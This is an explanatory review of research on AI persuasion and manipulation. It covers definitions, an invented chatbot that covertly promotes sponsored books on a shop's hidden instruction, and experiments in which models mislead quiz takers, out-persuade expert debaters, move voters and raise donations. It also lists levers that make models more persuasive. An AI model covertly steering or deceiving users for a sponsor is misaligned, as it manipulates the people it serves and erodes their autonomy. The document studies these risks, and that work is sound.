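# When AI persuades better than people: the cognitive and behavioural asymmetry and how societies might govern it

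## What persuasion, manipulation and asymmetry mean here

AI persuasion is the influence that artificial intelligence systems have on people's beliefs and behaviour through the text, speech and images those systems produce. Most research on it concerns text conversations with chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained to predict text. The training text often contains hundreds of billions of words or more, as Jones and Bergen note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). After this first stage of training, the model merely continues whatever text it receives. Developers then shape how it answers through post-training, often by rewarding the kind of answer that people prefer.

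Much of the concern over these systems is about an asymmetry between what a system can do to influence a person and what the person can do to understand the system, resist it or influence it in return.

### One conversation about a book

A reader asks a shopping chatbot for a book to take on holiday and mentions that she likes slow crime novels set in cold places. The chatbot lists several titles and recommends the first. According to the recommendation, the story is set in Iceland, the detective is patient, readers with her taste hardly ever abandon the book, and nothing else in the catalogue suits her as well. She chooses it, unable to see that the shop has instructed the model to steer customers towards certain titles, including this one.

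This invented conversation uses the set-up of a real experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of the titles in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from it. Without any steering, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Coercion plays no part in the story. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe it as influence through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. The shop would come close if the chatbot threatened to delete the reader's whole library unless she bought the book. Persuasion, in their usage, is influence on a belief or an action that the person can at least in theory resist, and it takes in fair and unfair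 means alike. (Some philosophers keep the word for the fair ones, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

Rational persuasion gives relevant facts or sound reasons, which the reader can check and reject. Mentioning the Icelandic setting and the patient detective qualifies if the book has them. If the model has no data on how often readers abandon the book, saying that they hardly ever do is deception, because it creates a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They call output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer; exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information; and does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A lie can meet these conditions, and so can a true remark that plays on someone's guilt.

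The sponsored book's place at the front of the row is a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how choices are arranged that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a harmless nudge, but a nudge that exploits a bias and hides its purpose starts to become manipulation. Salvi and colleagues found that placement accounted for little of the chatbot's influence. When the chatbot only placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% on an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When the model was instructed to persuade, 61.2% chose one.

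The shop's hidden instruction is harder to classify because every sentence in the chat could be true. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, would count it as manipulation. They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Covertness matters on this view because someone who knows she is being sold something can take that into account when she decides.

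The two definitions treat disclosure differently. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still took a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without a label, a difference that was not statistically significant. If covertness makes influence manipulative, the label removed much of what was wrong with the chatbot's influence but left most of its effect. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the label matters less, because a pitch that exploits a bias still does so when it is labelled. The most covert of the three persuasive versions, in which the model was instructed to conceal its persuasive aim, was also the least effective, with 40.7% taking a sponsored book.

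Real conversations mix these kinds of influence. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and shames the client about their body in the same session. Jones and Bergen doubt that these kinds of influence can be clearly separated in cases such as the selective use of true facts.

They also point to a difficulty peculiar to machines. The usual definitions of lying and manipulation rest on belief and intention, and people dispute whether a language model has either. One way round this is to describe where the behaviour comes from. A model may produce persuasive text because its training data contained such text, post-training rewarded it, or it was instructed to. El-Sayed and colleagues also avoid the question of what the model intends by referring to outputs "likely" to have certain effects. The question hardly arises in the bookshop example, because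 the intention came from the shop.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that persuasion can cause. Process harm occurs while the person is being influenced. The influence may bypass the person's reasoning by operating outside their awareness, or counter it by stirring up an emotion that they notice but that overrides their judgement. Outcome harm results from what the person then believes or does.

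Manipulation and a bad outcome can each occur without the other. Someone may argue honestly, from good evidence, for giving a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The speaker respects the listener's reason, but the child still falls ill. The holiday reader, by contrast, loves her Icelandic novel, has a good week and loses no money, but a hidden sponsor influenced a choice she thought was her own. Susser and colleagues consider this loss of autonomy a deeper harm of online manipulation than the economic one.

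The bookshop experiment offers some evidence on the opposite case. After choosing, each participant could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the group, and persuasion made no detectable difference, so steered readers valued their books about as much as the others did. Then the researchers revealed which titles had sponsors and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and by a negligible 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. Most of those who had kept their book still did, but a minority apparently valued it less once they knew how they had come to pick it.

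Whether advice to count calories helps or harms depends on whether the person is overweight or already underweight, which a developer usually cannot know. Manipulative techniques, however, leave evidence in the conversation itself. This is partly why El-Sayed and colleagues argue for working on process harms, those caused by how a system persuades. The drawback of this approach is that lost autonomy is much harder to measure than a medical bill.

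### What the asymmetry consists of

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, lists seven asymmetries between a person and a conversational agent: familiarity, emotional, continuity, information, strategic, intelligence and authority. He is writing about glasses with cameras and sensors that might one day track the wearer's pupils and pulse, whereas a text chatbot has only the user's words. He argues for these asymmetries but does not measure them. Still, his list is the fullest of its kind, and much of it applies to text chatbots too.

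Speed and breadth of information are the easiest part of the asymmetry to observe. In the contest reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. Rosenberg worries about a barrage of facts that nobody could verify in time. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition above, arguments in a language or jargon the listener cannot follow are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The definition does not settle whether dozens of intelligible claims in a quarter of an hour still count as reasons a person can inspect.

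Another asymmetry is knowledge of the person. A system may start with a profile of her interests and politics, and if not, it can ask her questions and store the answers. She learns nothing comparable about the system, because a chatbot's name, tone and apparent age are design choices. How much this knowledge adds to persuasion is disputed, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting.

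A system can also learn from reactions. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. An influence system would deliver a message, detect the response, adjust its tactics and repeat until it reached the sponsor's goal. Jones and Bergen point out that, over a longer period, developers could feed clicks or expressions of agreement from many users back into training. But the person may take each new persona for a stranger and use nothing learned from earlier encounters.

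A model's persistence and the ability to copy it matter even if no single message it writes is more persuasive than a human's. Jones and Bergen observe that a model faces none of the social, emotional or reputational consequences that make people give up a weak or shameful argument. Its text costs little to produce, and an operator can run many copies at once. El-Sayed and colleagues add that nobody reviews most of these conversations.

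Finally, the machine can infer more about the person than she can about it. *AI and My Values* (2026) uses "asymmetric relatability" to describe one side of this, in which the system seems human enough to trigger social responses but risks nothing in the exchange. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which concerns a hypothetical superintelligent agent, distinguishes two further obstacles. Opacity means that people lack the tools to see the agent's reasoning, a problem that research may solve. Incomprehensibility means that people could not follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it. In the holiday reader's case, the obstacle was simply that the shop had not shown her a short instruction, which she would have understood at once. Even so, only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot actively steered without a label reported noticing any bias, and 14.6% did with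 concealment.

Three of the asymmetries Rosenberg lists concern skill and standing. He uses "strategic asymmetry" to mean training in sales, negotiation, psychology and game theory beyond what any one person could master. His example is DeepNash, a system that learned to bluff human opponents at the board game Stratego. Intelligence asymmetry is an advantage in reasoning and planning. Authority asymmetry, unlike the other two, arises in the person, who defers to a system she believes is cleverer than she is. It depends only on that belief, so it can exist even where the system's judgement is poor.

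### Why knowing more is not the same as steering better

Some of these advantages are cognitive. They concern knowing and reasoning, and include breadth of information, intelligence, and the facts a system holds about a person. Others are behavioural and concern predicting and steering what people do. They include learning from reactions, strategic skill and persistence. The best available test suggests that a large cognitive advantage does not necessarily bring a large behavioural one.

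In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with AI models about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They measured both attitude (support for the petition) and behaviour (whether the person then signed it with a name and email address). The conversations changed both. In the second of their two studies, people who had talked with a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people in the control group. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signatures most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither distinguishable from zero.

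Supplying information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for producing signatures, at 16.2 points, against 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others. How much people felt they had learned correlated closely with the change in their attitudes but had no visible relation to signing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it but had not acted.

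Fifteen and eight data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The results therefore support only the modest claim that a system's lead in facts and argument does not predict how well it gets people to act. The reverse may also be true, since a system that only recorded which messages led to signatures could become good at collecting them without any knowledge of disarmament.

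### How experiments measure a persuasive effect

Most experiments on AI and political opinion share one design. In the contest with expert persuaders, participants first rated a policy stance on three items from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned them to talk with a persuader or, as a control, to chat with a language model about a neutral subject. Afterwards they rated the same items again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used a three-item scale in the same way, but also randomised the model, its post-training, whether the model had the participant's personal data, and which of eight rhetorical strategies it followed.

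Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so that easily persuaded people do not collect in one of them. The control chat catches movement that has nothing to do with the argument, since people may answer differently simply because they see the question a second time. If two groups start level and the persuaded group ends at an average of 58 while the control group ends at 53, the persuasive effect is 5 percentage points. (The published estimates also adjust for each person's starting attitude and for the issue.)

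Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This stops them from later choosing the analysis that makes their results look best, and it puts their wrong predictions on record. Salvi and colleagues, for example, had predicted that open labelling would make the chatbot less persuasive, and they had to report that they found no significant drop.

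Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay to the end. In two studies comparing AI with human persuaders, people were more likely to drop out of conversations with the humans than out of the others. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the AI's advantage under pessimistic assumptions about those who left, and the AI was still more persuasive.

An average shift of 5 points on such a scale can happen with or without anyone changing sides, so it is not equivalent to 5% of the vote. If 100 people all move from 60 to 65, the average rises by 5 and nobody changes sides. If five of them instead move from 0 to 100 and the rest stay put, the average also rises by 5, but five people have changed sides. Because the average change is the same in both cases, some researchers report conversions separately. In the contest, 48% of the people who had opposed a stance supported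 it after talking with an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with a human. The AI's average effect was about 14 points.

The contest measured persuasion on policy questions and did not test whether people would change their vote for a candidate. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in the conversation. Among the participants the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

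The scale also doesn't measure how the change came about. A shift of 10 points could come from sound evidence or from fearmongering. To tell which, researchers must measure a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques) separately from its efficacy (how far its conversations change what people believe or do). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that earlier experiments did not track how often models used manipulative cues or whether those cues were associated with changes in belief or behaviour.

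## How AI compares with people at changing minds

Until 2025, some researchers who compared language models with human persuaders found the models at least as persuasive, while others found them less so. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results and found no overall difference.

Hölbling and colleagues screened 112 papers and kept the seven that directly compared AI and human persuaders and reported enough statistics to combine. These papers contained 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants in total. Because the studies used different scales, the team converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference. The pooled figure was 0.02 in AI's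 favour, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from -0.05 to 0.09.

The comparisons behind that average differ widely. Seven of the 12 used a single written message with no conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already well out of date. In two comparisons, the researchers only asked readers how effective a vaccination message seemed, which can overstate real persuasion. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for subject and model together, the models did noticeably better against people in conversations than in one-off messages. But this analysis fitted five factors to 12 data points, and they warn that the pattern may not be real. The average therefore doesn't rule out a large advantage for a recent model in conversation, or for people with a good reason to try hard.

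### Paying people to try

One of the seven studies had given people such a reason. The current version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz that 888 people took for a reward, with ten questions and two possible answers to each. Some worked alone. Others discussed each question in a live chat with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. For each question, the software assigned the persuader either the right or the wrong answer to argue for. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

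Quiz takers gave the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude was better than people at both informing and misleading quiz takers. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, that share rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong one, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human.

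Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, mostly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no such difference. People seem to have learned to discount Claude's arguments once they had seen it fail, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

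The advantage also varied between models. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study, though DeepSeek still misled people more often than they did (34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2%). The researchers suspect that a confident tone helped both models, because words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for part of their influence. That explanation did not hold in the later contest with expert persuaders, where the AI models used fewer such words than the people did.

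Outside the laboratory, the best-known beneficial use of this ability is talking people out of conspiracy theories. According to Liu and colleagues, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's reported belief in a wide range of theories, from faked moon landings to plots involving vaccines. Two years later, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. This matches the quiz, in which the same model could inform or mislead people.

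### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The human persuaders in the quiz had a motive but no particular skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues sought people with both. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with a persuader or a control chatbot.

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy stances without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AIs were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

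The researchers recruited four kinds of human opponent. The first was a representative sample of the British public from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey participants. The second was drawn from a separate three-week tournament to find the most persuasive members of that public. In it, 1,154 people competed over four elimination rounds, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth. The third was debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters also voted on the ten policy stances that everyone had to argue. The fourth was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

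| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes of £250 to £1,000 for the top four; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
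| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill helped less than one might expect. Elite debaters' average effect was 3.6 points larger than that of random members of the public, and the AI's was 4.6 points larger than the debaters'. Because averages could hide a few gifted individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The largest was 9.9 points, about four points below the AI's.

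In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. AI's lead was larger with participants who initially disagreed with the stance (about 9 points) than with those already inclined to agree (about 4), and it held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined.

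Some of the rules worked against the humans. They could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply, so a canvasser with a good prepared paragraph had to retype it each time. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text. The models also started with a strategy already tested in a very large earlier experiment. But no human persuader in the first experiment had received detailed feedback on what was working, and the tournament winners knew only that they had kept advancing.

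### What coaching achieved

To give people that feedback, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their own transcripts, which were marked with how far each conversation had shifted the other person's view. At any point in a transcript, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they argued the same issues again for the same prizes.

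After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which is too small to distinguish from no improvement (the confidence interval runs from -0.5 to 2.5). They trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The 4.6 in the table differs slightly because it pools the AI's results across experiments.

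Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training people does not appear to close the gap with AI. The coached debaters had only eight hours of training, though, and their average effect of 9.7 points was the highest of any human group. Players of some board games have improved by studying programs that beat them, so longer practice might help more here too. In the experiment, only slowing the AI to human speed and cutting its messages to human length brought it down to the debaters' level.

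### A pound to keep or give away

A participant gives up nothing by moving a slider on an opinion scale. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding how much to donate, the participant talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers or, in the control group, with an AI about a neutral subject.

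The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the human canvassers, who came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as before. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, which had worked well in earlier research on getting people to act.

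Compared with the control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6%. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking with Claude than after talking with a canvasser, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more on average. Participants also rated Claude higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, including those about emotion and making a concrete plan to give. We probably can't learn much about technique from these ratings, since people who feel convinced may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

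However, Claude raised less than 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did, out of money that participants had only just received. Giving away part of a small windfall is a much easier decision than agreeing to a monthly payment, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that results might differ for large or recurring donations. The canvassers also had to type, when much of their experience was in talking to people. Even so, participants gave up real money, and a chatbot got more of it from them than professional fundraisers did. This is decent evidence about which persuader is better in a text chat, but much weaker evidence about how much an AI could raise for a charity or a fraudster.

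### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again. Of those from the first three experiments, 2,782 rated their agreement again, five to ten months after the conversation and mostly nearer ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, as already mentioned, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. That left the AI 1.5 points ahead. Participants from the donation experiment received a fresh £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they did with it. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

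These results should reassure people who worry that 15 minutes with a chatbot could permanently change someone's politics, since about 85% of the effect had disappeared. Most political decisions come weeks or months after a given conversation, and by then the better persuader's advantage is a point or two on a 100-point scale.

Still, it is surprising that any effect remained, because these people had discussed the subject with a stranger for only about 14 minutes, most of a year earlier. If they had only been saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear, the effect should have vanished. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did (14% compared with 5%). One might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, fast messages left people less time to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade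 sooner.

The fading of the effect also offers little protection if the persuader can choose when to talk to people. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last days before a vote, or hold several with the same person. It is not known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or even add to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

### Voters in three countries

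Opinions on policy also differ from votes for a candidate. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues came closer to real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

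The conversations lasted only three rounds of messages. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on existing supporters. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

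Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 national elections, and found larger shifts. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes opposition voters moving by 10 points or more in many cases. The effect also reached at least 10 points in Massachusetts, on a ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. People may be harder to move on a contest they have heard argued for years, as Americans had with Trump, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish that.

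David Rand, a senior member of the team, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But comparing the chats with adverts doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because people in a chat have agreed to pay attention and can raise objections and get answers. The published accounts mention no human persuaders, so these experiments show that a conversation with AI can move voters, but not whether a conversation with a person would have moved them less.

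How far these shifts would change election results is uncertain. In an AFP report carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, Rand said that about one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, switched when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. He added that intentions are not the same as votes. The American participants took part about two months before polling day, and only about a third of the effect remained after one month. Before the election, they would also have heard from the other side, and some would not have voted at all. The petition experiments described earlier are another reason for caution, because the conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

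### Conversations that remain untested

All of these contests took place in writing. Someone speaking in a courtroom or on a doorstep can draw on rapport, reputation and physical presence, which come across poorly in a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that these advantages are modest at most. Political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than similar messages in text, and skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding comes from comparing an AI with a person in the room. Speaking would also slow the AI to a pace at which people can listen, and when it was limited to human speed in writing, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

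The persuaders and their audiences were strangers, too. Much persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, and a message from someone the reader knows can be unusually effective. An AI that outargues a stranger may still have less influence than a sister or a family doctor. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part either, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they might do better than the people who did.

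The audience may matter more than any of this. Many of the paid volunteers in the contest with experts came back for further sessions, but AI already led in their first, so practice at taking part does not explain its lead. People who would never sign up for such a conversation may still respond differently, and outside a study nobody pays them to stay. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore a source they dislike.

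## Why volume of information persuades, and what happens to accuracy

The best-supported explanation for why AI models persuade better than expert persuaders starts with their higher throughput, meaning that they write much more in the same time. A faster writer can make more claims in a conversation, and conversations with more claims tend to change opinions more. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 fact-checkable claims in the average AI conversation, or one every 23 seconds over a typical 14 minutes. Most people would need longer than that to look up a single claim, and the participants also had to read the messages and write replies, which left them no time to check the claims.

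### What made the models more persuasive

Much of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The experiments drew 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Talking with a model changed opinions more than reading its arguments did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more than that. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

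The researchers then compared the levers that someone building a persuasive AI could pull:

| Lever | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, not only to "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, in open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, in developers' finished models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
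| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The reward model in the table is a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* puts the largest gain from post-training at 51%. With a reward model, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no measurable gain.

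Reward models did less to make the commercial models persuasive, perhaps because each model's drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much. The developers' own post-training mattered a lot. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. On the trend they fitted, even a hundredfold increase in training compute would add only 3.2 points. Larger models were reliably more persuasive among the open models, which all received the same post-training, but size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness among the commercial models. A campaign that cannot afford the largest model could therefore still build a very persuasive one.

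The most persuasive of the eight prompts asked for facts and evidence, and its effect was 27% larger than that of the basic instruction. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to that person's values. These techniques may still work well for human campaigners, since people may respond less to listening and shared values when they come from an AI.

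Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also increased claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. When told to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasive effect. The correlation was 0.77, but its strength is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99. Across every condition in the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among the developers' finished models, it accounted for 75%.

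Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model using the persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the *Science* experiments, and counted 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the earlier rate. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled.

### Slowing the AI down

In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested throughput more directly by making one group of AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and limiting their messages to about the length of a debater's. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI lasted as many turns as those with the fast one, so a difference in the number of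 turns cannot explain the drop.

Participants' ratings also suggest that the AI persuaded through information. When the AI was slow, their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points out of 100. Enjoyment and the sense of being understood fell only about half as much, and people found the slow AI more human.

Because people were randomly assigned to the fast or the slow AI, we can be fairly confident that the limits caused the loss of persuasive effect. It is harder to say which part of the limits mattered, because they made the messages shorter and slower and reduced the number of claims at the same time. For example, a wait of a minute and a half might bore people or give them time to think of objections.

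The debaters' figures also suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. Coaching raised their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies an increase from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI still made 12 claims, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have remained somewhat more persuasive.

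### How to read a fit of 0.89

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. They plotted each condition's average persuasive effect against its average number of claims, using a logarithmic scale for the claims, on which going from 5 to 10 is the same step as going from 20 to 40. A straight line through the points accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between the conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone.

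Two further analyses support the idea that the number of claims matters. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a reliable difference between AI and human persuaders. When they analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, so message length alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The R² of 0.89 was calculated from 13 points, each an average over at least 179 fact-checked conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the number of claims in a single conversation would predict far less well how much that person changes their mind.

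Researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random. The conditions differed in who was persuading, how fast they wrote and how well they had prepared, and anything that tends to rise with the number of claims could produce the same correlation. For example, a debater who knows the subject well will probably make more claims and also answer objections better, and the better answers might be what persuades people. The *Science* experiments come closer to showing cause because software assigned the prompts at random. But an instruction to supply facts can change the tone and the choice of arguments as well as the number of claims. To test whether the number of claims itself persuades, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the length, speed and quality of the messages the same.

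### Why many claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the number of claims might matter, but they cannot distinguish among them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the total effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves.

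A chatbot might argue for a new tram line with 20 claims about journey times, air quality, shop takings and road accidents. If each claim adds a little, deleting any of them would weaken the case slightly. But if the listener cares only about road accidents, a chatbot that knew this could delete almost all the other claims and lose nothing. A system that knew its listener well could then persuade with very few claims. The small gain from personal data in the *Science* experiments gives little support to this idea, but the models may not have had the right data. They had the person's age, politics and written explanation of their opinion, none of which necessarily reveals which argument would work.

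If people are judging by the length of the list, padding would also persuade them, including claims they only skim. It might then help to teach them that a language model can list many reasons for almost any position, so a long list is weak evidence that the position is right.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also checked whether the claims were true, using an AI fact-checker with web search to score all 466,769 of them from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, a fairly lenient threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

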